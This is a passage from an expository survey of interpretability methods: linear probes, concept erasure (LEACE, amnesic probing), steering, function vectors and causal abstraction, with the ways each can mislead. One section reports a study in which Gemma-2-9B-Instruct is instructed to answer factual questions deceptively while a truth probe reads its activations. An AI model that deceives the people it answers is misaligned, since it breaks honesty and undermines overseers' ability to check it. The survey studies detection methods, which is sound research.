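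Hewitt and colleagues accept this and treat the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property. On this view, a low loss for the linear truth probe is evidence that the layer encodes the labels linearly, and a high loss is evidence only against linear encoding. The loss does not show that the labels stand for truth.

Suppose that common belief agrees with truth on 95% of the 1,000 statements, and that a probe learns to read common belief perfectly from the first 100 labels. Each remaining label then takes −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits, for a total of about 358 bits, compared with 360 for the truth probe in the earlier example. If common belief is easier to read than truth, a preference for short codes will favour the wrong probe. Conditional probing could help, but only if the researcher suspected common belief and could add it to the baseline,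 for instance by surveying people about each statement.

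## Testing whether the network uses what the probe reads

Even if a truth probe is simple, selective and accurate on new statements, later layers may not use the direction it reads. To find out, a researcher has to change the activations and observe the model's behaviour. Deleting the direction (ablation) tests whether the behaviour depends on it, and adding to it (steering) tests whether it can change the behaviour.

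### Deleting a direction

If w is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length one, the part of an activation that lies along w is (h·w)w. Ablation subtracts this part:

h' = h − (h·w)w

Since w·w = 1, the product w·h' is zero for every activation, so the probe gives every statement the same reading. The researcher then runs the remaining layers on h' and checks whether the model still classifies the statements correctly.

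Deleting the direction a probe reads disables that probe, but another one may still work. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of an activation that contains a label y twice, h = (y, y). If the probe reads only the first coordinate, deleting its direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second coordinate just as accurately.

Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*, therefore repeats the deletion. It trains a new linear classifier on the edited activations, deletes the direction it uses, and continues until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label. Ravfogel and colleagues developed the method to remove gender from word vectors. At first, a linear classifier could tell male-associated words from female-associated ones with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds its accuracy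 was 49.3%, but a probe with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%, because the method removes only what linear probes can read.

### Exact linear erasure

Repeated deletion often removes more than it needs to. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues prove that the lowest loss a linear probe can achieve equals that of the best constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average activation. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear probe's average output for a class equals its output for the class's average activation. For any convex loss, such as cross-entropy, the average loss within the class is at least the loss at that average output. If all classes have the same average activation, they also share that output, so the probe does no better than if it gave every example the same output.

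The method changes the activations as little as possible while making the averages equal:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, and W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. P keeps only the directions that correlate with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that P keeps at most one direction when the label has two values, such as true and false. In that case, the formula subtracts a multiple of the difference between the two class averages.

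Deleting a single direction can thus be enough if it is the right one. In Jiang's example, the class averages differ along the diagonal, and deleting the diagonal turns (y, y) into (0, 0). The weights of a trained probe usually point in a different direction, because training also adapts them to correlations among the coordinates. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one projection along the difference between averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of iterative projection, and changed the similarities between other words less.

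The guarantee covers the average loss but not every way of using a weighted sum. Suppose a weighted sum equals 1 for two thirds of the true statements and −2 for the rest, with the signs reversed for false statements. The sum averages zero for both classes, but its sign still correctly classifies two thirds of the statements.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words. They used iterative projection to delete a property from the last layer's activations, then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

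Any large deletion can do damage, so they also deleted the same number of random directions. As a second control, they gave the deleted labels back as extra inputs and retrained the output step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the labels is enough to explain the damage.

The table gives their results in percent. BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any deletion was 94%.

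| Deleted property | Directions deleted | Accuracy of a linear probe before deletion | Word prediction after deletion | Word prediction after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Parts of speech, detailed | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Parts of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
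| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A linear probe could find phrase boundaries, but deleting the information about them did not hurt word prediction. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much deleting each property hurt prediction (p = 0.87), although a sample of six can reveal only a strong relationship. When BERT had to predict hidden words instead, deleting phrase-boundary information lowered performance by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than the random deletions did.

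The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because deleting 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations leaves only 30, and random deletion did nearly as much damage. When Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, random deletion did more damage than iterative projection for two of the three properties. LEACE needed to delete only 41 directions for grammatical relations, which lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 86.8%. Deleting 41 random directions lowered it to 93.7%. BERT does seem to use grammatical relations, but removing them lowers accuracy by closer to 7 points than 87.

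### Deleting more than the named property

Deleting random directions controls for how much is deleted, but not for what other information lies along the probe's direction. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* proves that a probe can give weight to a correlated property even if the property it is meant to detect would be enough to classify every example correctly. This can happen because standard training favours a wide margin between the decision boundary and the nearest examples, and using the correlated property can widen that margin.

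Suppose a layer stores truth t in one coordinate and common belief b in another, each as +1 or −1, and the truth probe has learned the direction (0.8, 0.6). Deleting this direction changes the belief coordinate from b to 0.64b − 0.48t. For a statement that is both true and widely believed, the belief coordinate falls from 1 to 0.16. A model that uses only common belief might now give wrong answers, and the researcher would conclude that the model had been using truth.

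The paper demonstrates this failure on classifiers that ignored the deleted property. One classifier detected whether two sentences contradict each other. Its training data held the presence of negation words constant, so it had no reason to rely on them. When iterative projection deleted negation using data in which negation and contradiction were correlated, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance, and amnesic probing would have wrongly indicated that it used negation. In an artificial task, even a few deletions made a classifier depend on a property that it had previously ignored.

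Giving the labels back does not rule out this error, because the retrained output step can use them even if the original network never did. LEACE doesn't avoid it either, because if true statements are more widely believed than false ones, the difference between the class averages includes a difference in belief. The researcher has to balance the statements so that truth and belief are independent.

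Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both kinds of error in BERT, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", where the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". They trained separate probes for the grammatical number of each noun on data in which the two were independent, and applied these probes to the edited activations. Completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, measures how fully an edit changes the target property, and selectivity here measures how well it preserves the other one. Iterative projection scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. A method that used the same kind of classifiers to push activations to the opposite value, from singular to plural or back, scored 1.00 and 0.72.

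Canby and colleagues suggest that deleting a value is less reliable than replacing it because no possible input corresponds to the result. For example, "the boy" has the plural counterpart "the boys", but English has no noun phrase without number. Deletion may also have affected the measurement, since their probes were never trained on activations without number. Replacing a value, as interchange interventions do with parts of real activations, is at least meant to produce a state that the network could normally reach.

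### Training a fresh probe after the deletion

In a June 2026 paper, Jiang argues that ablating a probe's direction cannot show whether a network needs a property unless the researcher then trains a new probe on the edited activations. Jiang trained 60 small networks with four layers and 128-dimensional activations, using five architectures and training each four times on each of three tasks. The tasks were to track whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones so far, the result of a series of rearrangements of three objects, and the depth of nested brackets.

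Deleting one direction left a fresh probe's accuracy within 0.02 of the original in 58 of the 60 cases. With the bits and rearrangements, the deletion reduced the networks' task accuracy by at most 4.9%, which made the direction look unimportant. With the brackets, it could reduce task accuracy by close to a third, although a fresh probe could still read the depth perfectly.

Jiang then used iterative projection to delete up to 100 directions. In nine of the ten combinations of architecture and task for bits and rearrangements, the networks lost between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced that accuracy by at most 4%. The small effects of deleting one direction had therefore been misleading.

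These numbers need some caution because in 12 of the 15 combinations, some networks reached the limit of 100 directions before a fresh probe fell to chance. For one architecture, fresh probes could still tell odd from even with 86% accuracy on average. The probes also read the answer that the networks had to output, mostly at or near the last layer, so it is unsurprising that the networks failed without it. A truth probe on a model that is summarising an article would be a harder case. Jiang repeated the test on two pretrained models with 130 and 160 million parameters, after further training on the bits task. The models lost 89% and 71% of their accuracy above chance, but only 4 of the 16 pretrained runs reached chance within the limit of 256 directions.

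A single deletion can also be uninformative because it barely changes the activations. In the 130-million-parameter model, the activations varied no more along the probe's direction for odd and even than along a random direction. Deleting the probe's direction therefore changed them very little, so the drop of 0.02% doesn't show whether the model used the property.

Jiang concludes that when a fresh probe succeeds, the size of the drop doesn't show whether the network needed the property. That is right, but if deleting random directions with the same amount of variation does no harm, as in Jiang's controls, a large drop still shows that the network's behaviour depends on something along the probe's direction. Canby and colleagues make the related point that a fresh probe can learn to use a second copy of the information, which a frozen network cannot do.

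### Splitting a truth probe into features

A probe's direction can combine signals that the network uses with signals it does not use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, September 2026) decomposes such a direction in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model from 2024. The researchers instructed the model to answer deceptively when judging factual statements as true or false. A truth probe on layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

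They used a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each activation as a sum of features, each with its own direction and strength. They ranked its 16,384 features by how closely their directions aligned with the probe's weights. They also ranked them by the estimated effect of a small change in each feature on the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common. The table shows the results of deleting sets of 16 features, where a flip is a change in the model's answer.

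| Deleted features | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Largest estimated effect on the answer | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Largest contribution to the probe's actual readings | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features most aligned with the probe mainly affected its reading, while those high in both rankings had twice the effect on answers. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the features driving behaviour cannot be identified from a probe's weights. The fourth row limits this conclusion, because its features changed both the reading and the answers the most, and flipped nearly as many answers as deleting the probe's whole direction did (18.1%). Unlike the first set, these features were selected partly by how active they were. A feature that aligns closely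 with the probe can contribute almost nothing if it is rarely active.

It is also unclear whether the features that drive behaviour represent truth. Deleting the features near the top of both rankings flipped 90 of 800 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the model did not become more honest. A general tendency to answer "True" and a signal for truth would explain this pattern equally well.

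### Decodable but inert

Steering adds a multiple of a vector v to the activation, h' = h + αv. Steering along a direction that a probe reads accurately can still leave behaviour unchanged, as happened with the robot probe.

The same mismatch occurs in image recognition. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, divided the units of each layer in four networks into 16 groups, according to how active they were and how differently they responded to a given class of image. Linear probes worked best on the groups that responded much more, or much less, to that class than to others. Deleting most of these groups made little difference. Deleting highly active units that responded more to the class than to others did the most damage.

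A probe's accuracy also doesn't show at which layer the information matters most. In Jiang's 160-million-parameter model, a probe for bracket depth was most accurate at layer 11, but deleting the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7.

### Steerable but not decodable

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, April 2026) examines the opposite mismatch in function vectors. A function vector is the average activation on prompts with worked examples of a task, minus the average on prompts without examples. Adding it to the model's activations on a new prompt can make the model perform the task without examples.

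Nadaf tested 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. He decoded answers with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to the activations at each layer, and checked whether the correct token was among the ten most likely. Steering and decoding both met a 10% accuracy threshold in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model. Only steering met it in ten, and only decoding in three. For the capitals task in Llama-3.1-8B, steering at layer 4 reached 88.0% accuracy, while the logit lens never exceeded 5.6%.

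The logit lens read activations from prompts without examples or steering, so the ten cases are less paradoxical than they sound. A vector that makes a model name capitals doesn't have to contain any capital's name, because later layers can retrieve it. Nadaf likewise concludes that function vectors encode instructions rather than answers.

The scoring may also have widened the gap. Steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in a short output, while the logit lens was scored only on the next token. Even after steering, the lens found at most 7.8% of capitals at any layer of the Llama model. At the last layer, the lens is the same computation that produces the model's next token, so many of the outputs counted as successful probably did not begin with the expected token.

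Nadaf then trained probes with a hidden layer of 1,024 units and compared each with a control probe trained on shuffled answers. These probes recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. When the task was to name a word's first letter in the instruction-tuned Gemma model, the probe was 91.2% accurate, compared with 8.1% for the logit lens and 34.6% for the control. In these five cases, the information was present but not in a form that the output step could read.

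The control also revealed six false positives, one in each model, all on the task of naming an object's colour. The probes included the right colour in their ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time, but the control probes did so 88% to 99% of the time. A probe can succeed on this task without using the activation, by listing the few common colours. Three of these six combinations were among the ten cases, and they remain undecoded along with two others. Since no task had more than 95 distinct inputs, a probe trained on more data might still decode the answers.

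### What compensation does to null results

A researcher may erase truth from one layer, confirm that a fresh probe is at chance, and find that the model's answers do not change. The model may still normally use the erased signal. If the erasure affects only the activation at the final full stop, the names of the city and country remain available at earlier positions. Later attention heads can copy them from there, and later layers can recompute whether the statement is true. The unchanged answers show that the model can do without a linearly readable truth signal at that layer and position, but they do not show that it normally ignores the signal.

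Compensation cannot explain every null result. In one of Jiang's networks, after 23 deletions at the last layer, a newly trained probe scored 51.4% on the bits task, where chance is 50%, yet the network lost no accuracy. There were no later layers to recompute the answer, so the activation probably still contained it in a nonlinear form.

To keep later layers from restoring the erased information in linear form, Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE to every layer in turn, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. But each additional erasure may also remove correlated properties, which makes a drop in performance harder to attribute to truth. A null result from steering is also hard to interpret, since later layers may cancel the added vector, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or strength.

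Positive results support narrower claims than researchers often draw from them. If deleting a direction does far more damage than comparable random deletions, the model's behaviour depends on something along that direction. If adding a vector changes the answers, the vector is enough to redirect the model, but the model may not normally use that direction. The effect may run through a pathway that is usually inactive.

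The researcher again needs popular falsehoods and obscure truths to attribute either effect to truth. If adding the probe's direction makes the model accept whatever statement it is reading, the direction may represent truth, common belief or the answer "True". Deleting the direction is more informative. If the model can then no longer reject popular falsehoods but can still identify which statements people commonly believe, the direction probably represents something closer to truth.

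## How any network can be matched to any algorithm

Ablation and steering usually test one property at a time, while causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network implements a whole algorithm. A researcher writes down an algorithm, matches its variables to parts of the network's activations, and swaps these parts between inputs. If the network's outputs change as the algorithm's would under the same swaps, the researcher concludes that the network implements the algorithm.

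Matching an algorithm to a network usually depends on a second trained model, and if that model is flexible enough, almost any algorithm fits. This is true even though the network's behaviour has to change in a specific way, which makes the test look harder to pass than a test of a probe's accuracy.

### Swapping one variable

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, used a task from psychological research on relational reasoning. The input is four objects, and the correct answer is

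(a == b) == (c == d)

where == is true if its two sides are the same. The answer is therefore true if both pairs match or if neither does. One algorithm for this task first computes two inner variables, L = (a == b) and R = (c == d), and then compares them.

For the input (1, 2, 5, 5), L is false and R is true, so the answer is false. For a second input, (6, 6, 3, 4), L is true and R is false, so the answer is also false. Replacing the first input's value of L with the second's makes both variables true, which changes the algorithm's answer to true. If the network stores L in some part of its activation, copying that part from the second input to the first should change the network's answer to true as well. Copying the second input's answer could not cause this change, because that answer was false.

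To say which part of the activation stands for L, the researcher needs an alignment map φ, an invertible function that re-describes the activation in new coordinates. Some of these coordinates belong to L, some to R, and the rest to neither. With the first input as the "base" and the second as the "source", an interchange intervention on L produces the activation

h' = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the coordinates for L taken from φ(h_source))

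The remaining layers then run on h'. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

### Searching for a rotation

Individual neurons are often the wrong coordinates. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two neurons that computes "p and q", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Rounded, its neurons are

H₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and H₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

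and it answers "true" if H₁ + H₂ is greater than 1.8. Take a base input with p false and q true, which gives the activation (−0.34, 0.94), and a source input with both true, which gives (0.60, 1.28). With p taken from the source, the algorithm's answer is "true". But copying the first neuron gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to only 1.54, so the network still answers "false".

The network's neurons are the inputs p and q rotated by 20 degrees. If φ rotates them back, the base becomes (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's now gives (1, 1), which φ⁻¹ turns into (0.60, 1.28). These add up to 1.88, and the network correctly outputs "true".

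Distributed alignment search, introduced by Geiger and colleagues, finds such rotations by training. The researcher freezes the network, picks a layer and decides how many coordinates to assign to each variable. The researcher's hypothesized algorithm supplies the training labels, which are the correct answers for many swaps, and gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the network's answers match them.

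On the equality task, in a network with 16 neurons per layer, the search reached an accuracy of 1.00 at the first layer with eight coordinates for each variable. This was measured on the swaps used for training. Matches to individual neurons reached at most 0.73, where chance is 0.50. Accuracy stayed close to chance at every layer for a rival algorithm that stores only the first object and does all the comparing at the end.

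Even a perfect score may not show what the matched coordinates contain. Geiger and colleagues also studied a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. They found a perfect match for a variable that records whether the first word implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal". They then trained a second rotation inside the matched coordinates, which split them almost perfectly (0.98) into one part for each word. BERT apparently stored the two words at this layer rather than the relation between them. The coordinates for L in the equality network could not be split this way, which supports the claim that they contain the comparison itself.

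### Why every algorithm fits

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be a rotation. Geiger and colleagues noted that their method would also make sense with nonlinear maps, which are just harder to implement. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network perfectly, under five assumptions:

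- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts and digital images can.
- Every layer is injective.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would lead the rest of the network to produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

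The first four are mild. Transformers almost always satisfy the second. A language model with a large vocabulary may be unable to produce certain tokens, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

An absurd algorithm for the truth example shows how the proof works. Suppose a model correctly answers "True" or "False" to every statement in a dataset. The algorithm computes two variables directly from the statement. E is true if the statement has an even number of letters. S is true if E matches the statement's truth value. The algorithm answers "True" if E and S are equal, which always gives the right answer.

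"Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four" has 30 letters and is true, so E and S are both true. "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" has 23 letters, so E is false. If we replace the first statement's E with the second's, E becomes false and S stays true. The algorithm therefore predicts that the model will call the first statement false, although both statements are true.

An unrestricted map can make this happen. Because no two statements share an activation, we can number the statements and let φ write each statement's number into every coordinate of its re-described activation. If the first statement is number 17 and the second is number 42, the swap produces a mixture with 42 in the coordinate for E and 17 everywhere else. No statement produces this mixture by itself, so φ⁻¹ can send it to any activation that is still free. We can tell from the mixture which two statements went into it, and hence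 what the algorithm would answer, so we choose a free activation from which the remaining layers output "False".

There is always an unused activation available. If an activation clearly leads to "False", so do all the activations close enough to it, and there are too many of these to list as 1, 2, 3 and so on. The statements and their mixtures can be listed this way, so they cannot use up all those activations. Assigning an unused activation to every other mixture in the same way gives an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%. The full proof goes through the network layer by layer, since an algorithm may have variables at several stages.

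In this construction, the map performs all of the algorithm's computation. The network only has to provide distinct activations for the map to read and at least one activation that triggers each answer. It does not need any tendency to count letters.

The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could find it by training. Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as an extreme form of overfitting, because it uses complete information about the network's activations and doesn't establish whether the map works on inputs that weren't used to build it.

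### What trained maps achieve

Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map and tested them on new swaps. The identity map leaves the activation unchanged, so each variable has to match a group of neurons. An orthogonal map can rotate or reflect the activation, much like the maps in the original method. The third kind, a reversible network, is a neural network whose layers can all be undone exactly, and it can bend the space of activations.

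On the equality task, the orthogonal maps were accurate at the first layer and much less accurate at the third, as in the original study, while reversible networks were close to perfect at all three layers. A researcher who used only orthogonal maps might conclude that the network stores the two comparisons early on and has merged them by the third layer. The largest reversible network still reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights, which cannot do the task.

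For the rival algorithm that stores only the first object, no trained map scored much above 50%, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect one exists. When the reversible network was trained on 1.28 million swaps, it did not exceed 55% even on those swaps, but when it was trained on only 1,000, it reached over 99% on them. It could memorise a small set, but it was probably too small to represent the complicated function that the full set required. A low score can therefore be due to the map, just as a failed probe can be due to the probe.

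The most telling experiment used networks whose algorithm the researchers knew. The task compares three pairs of objects. Call the results P, Q and R, each true if the pair matches. The correct answer is

(P and Q) or (Q and R)

which is logically the same as Q and (P or R). An algorithm can follow either formula, and the two have different inner variables. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to compute the variables of the first formula in its second layer, and another to compute those of the second. Orthogonal maps identified the right algorithm in both cases. They matched it perfectly, while the wrong algorithm scored about 0.75 in the first network and 0.65 in the second. Reversible networks matched both algorithms almost perfectly in both networks, so a researcher who used only these maps could not have told which algorithm either network had learned.

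### Untrained language models that pass

Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. In this task, a model completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one inner variable to record whether the giver is the first or the second person introduced, then answers with the other person's name. If the variable's value for the mango sentence is replaced with its value from a sentence in which the first person is the giver, the answer should change to "Kristi".

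Only the two larger models learn this task in training. With a reversible network as the map, all four sizes reached 100% alignment with the algorithm before the models had any training. After training, the two small models still could not do the task, but they could be aligned with the algorithm imperfectly. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the activations of small models become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which would make it harder for the map to extract the necessary information.

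These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The assumption matters for activations that no swap has altered. Because φ⁻¹ exactly undoes φ, these activations come back unchanged, so no map can correct the network's ordinary mistakes. But a swap between two different sentences usually creates a mixture that neither sentence produces, and φ can be chosen so that this mixture leads to the right answer. Interchange-intervention accuracy measures only the answers after swaps, so a network can score 100% without being able to do the task.

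An untrained model's middle layer still distinguishes one sentence from another. The map trains on a million swaps, each with its correct answer. It can learn to read the giver's position from the coordinates that come from one sentence and the two names from the coordinates that come from the other. It must then learn which activations make the random later layers output "Juana" and which make them output "Kristi". The map has then learned the task, and the model serves as a fixed code for its input and output. Consistent with this account, the loss of the map for the untrained 31-million-parameter model stayed flat for thousands of steps and then fell suddenly, as often happens when a network learns a rule.

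Simpler maps are less able to do this. Sutter and colleagues tested maps on the 410-million-parameter model throughout its training. The model began to master the task around step 3,000. A reversible network with eight layers scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Reversible networks with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. Orthogonal maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own.

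Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that the orthogonal maps were measuring what the model had learned, but say they cannot justify it formally. The maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so they may have learned some of the task themselves.

### Testing the map on new names

In these experiments, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. Sutter and colleagues repeated the test on the 410-million-parameter model with names that were not in the map's training set. The untrained model now failed, even with a reversible network of 16 layers. In the trained model, the reversible networks still scored perfectly, and the orthogonal map did reasonably well.

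One would expect this if the map had learned the task in place of the untrained model. An unfamiliar name gives the map no information about which activations will make random layers output that name. A trained model already has a general way to copy a name from earlier in the sentence, which a map can use for any name.

Requiring generalisation is therefore useful, but it does not catch every false match. The equality task uses random vectors as objects, so every test involved new objects, and the untrained network still exceeded 80%. In the task with three pairs, the reversible networks matched the wrong algorithm on new objects about as well as the right one. Testing on new names caught a false match in a model that had not learned the task. When a model has learned the task, a map for the wrong algorithm can also use the model's real abilities, and may generalise as well as a map for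 the right one.

A failed alignment is also hard to interpret. Sutter and colleagues tested five copies of the 410-million-parameter model trained from different random starting points. One learned the task, but even a reversible network could not align it with the algorithm. They suspect that the reversible network's training went wrong, since they had not tuned it extensively.

### What linear maps can and cannot justify

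Orthogonal maps escape the theorem because they cannot choose a separate destination for each mixture. If P projects an activation onto the directions that belong to a variable, the swap always gives

h' = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

In the network for "p and q", this means adding (0.94, 0.34) to the base, which is exactly how the network's own activation changes when p changes from false to true. An orthogonal map cannot store a list of answers. The researcher can choose the directions, but the same ones must work for every pair of inputs, and the later layers must respond correctly to the shift.

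A large layer still has many directions to choose from. Geiger and colleagues ran their search on untrained networks for the equality task, whose inputs had 16 dimensions. Accuracy did not rise above chance in small networks, but it did when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. They took these results as evidence that the method cannot create new behaviour out of random structure, but the results support that only for the small networks. A large enough random layer has some directions that happen to affect the output in the desired way.

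Using linear maps also requires assuming that the network encodes the variables linearly. If it does not, linear maps can miss an algorithm that the network uses, as happened with the smallest recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues studied. Nonlinear maps can capture nonlinear codes, but they may fit anything. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

They point out that this is the old dispute about probes in a new form, and that the dispute was never settled. The partial remedies for probes also apply here. Arora and colleagues had already applied control tasks to alignment methods in 2024, and a researcher can report accuracy for maps of increasing complexity rather than for a single kind. Comparison with an untrained copy of the network would have exposed the problem in the Pythia experiments, but it would not have helped with the task with three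 pairs, where the question was which of two algorithms a trained network used. Linear maps are not fully safe either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found linear maps that joined unrelated directions into a variable that the network does not have.

### Many explanations of one small network

Several explanations can fit a network equally well even without such flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on logical functions such as XOR so that they could list every candidate explanation instead of searching for a good one.

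Two common strategies for explaining a network's behaviour each produced many perfect matches. The first looks for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then interprets its neurons as logical operations. In one XOR network, 85 different circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each had about 536 valid interpretations on average. That makes roughly 45,000 explanations of a function with four possible inputs. The second strategy, used by distributed alignment search, starts from an algorithm and looks for matching parts of the activations. This strategy produced 159 perfect matches.

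Some of the ambiguity comes from choosing what a neuron's high value means. Suppose one hidden neuron is high when a or b is true, another is high unless both are true, and the output is high when both neurons are high. If "high" means "true" throughout, the network computes "(a or b) and not (a and b)". But we can equally read the hidden neurons' high values as "false". The first then computes "neither a nor b", the second computes "a and b", and the output is true if neither of these holds. Both descriptions are correct and have three operations, so we cannot choose between them by simplicity. Méloux and colleagues likewise argue that simplicity does not single out one explanation.

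XOR is an extreme case because its four inputs allow only twelve swaps between different inputs, which gives few chances to catch a wrong explanation. A task with more inputs allows many more swaps, but more swaps of the same kind cannot distinguish two variables that agree on every input, as truth and common belief do in many datasets.

Two matches can differ in ways that don't matter. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, studied which re-descriptions of an activation preserve the link between its parts and an algorithm's variables. They proved that, if each variable has its own block of coordinates, any invertible change within a block preserves the link. Moving coordinates to new positions also preserves it, provided that the researcher keeps track of which variable each one belongs to. Any other re-description breaks the link for at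 least one possible set of variables.

Their example of a harmful change replaces two binary coordinates (x₁, x₂) with (x₁ XOR x₂, x₂). In the old coordinates, a researcher can set the first variable to 0 by setting x₁ to 0. In the new ones, the researcher has to copy the second coordinate into the first to do the same thing, and has to read both coordinates to recover the first variable. Two researchers can therefore agree about the algorithm if they find the same blocks but describe the contents differently. If their maps mix the blocks, the researchers may be making different claims about what the network computes.

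Whether an explanation has to be unique depends on its purpose. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it predicts the network's behavior and lets people control it. For someone who only wants to change a model's answers, any of several equivalent explanations may be enough. The letter-counting algorithm would also meet this standard for every swap covered by its map, because the map already contains the answers. To be useful, an explanation must correctly predict how the network responds to inputs and interventions that were not used to fit the map.

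## Causal tests that linear maps pass falsely

A linear map cannot memorise an answer for every swap, but it can connect two directions that the network doesn't connect. Suppose one direction varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while another could change the output but never varies with the input. Swapping activations along the diagonal between them makes differences in the first direction change the second, and so change the output.

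### The diagonal in coordinates

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that copies a number. It turns the input x into the activation h = (x, 0, x) and then computes

y = 2h₂ + h₃ = x

The number reaches the output through the third coordinate. The first coordinate also contains the number but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output if it weren't always zero.

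With 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying either the first or the second coordinate from source to base leaves the output at 1. The two activations differ by 4/√2 along the diagonal v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, so swapping along v adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0) to the base. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had copied the third coordinate.

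This works because a swap along a direction uses that direction both to measure the difference between the inputs and to write it back. A swap along the diagonal measures a difference in the first coordinate and writes half of it into the second.

The same could happen with the truth example. Suppose one coordinate in a layer records whether a statement has an even number of letters, and no later layer reads that coordinate. If the researcher combines it with a direction that makes the model answer "True", swaps will make the answer depend on whether the number of letters is even.

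### A learned direction in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, using indirect object identification, the task from the Pythia experiments. The giver's name appears twice in each sentence, and the right answer is the other person's name. Wang and colleagues had already found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name.

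The signal travels through the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. It can therefore bypass layer 8's MLP, the block that processes each position separately. This MLP has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation cannot affect anything downstream.

The researchers used distributed alignment search to train one direction in the MLP's hidden activation and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then removed the part of each direction that doesn't affect later computation. For the residual stream, they kept only the part that the three main name-copying heads read. The table shows how much each swap reduced the log odds of the right name over the other name. A 100% reduction brings the average log odds to zero, where the two names are equally likely.

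| What the swap replaces | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

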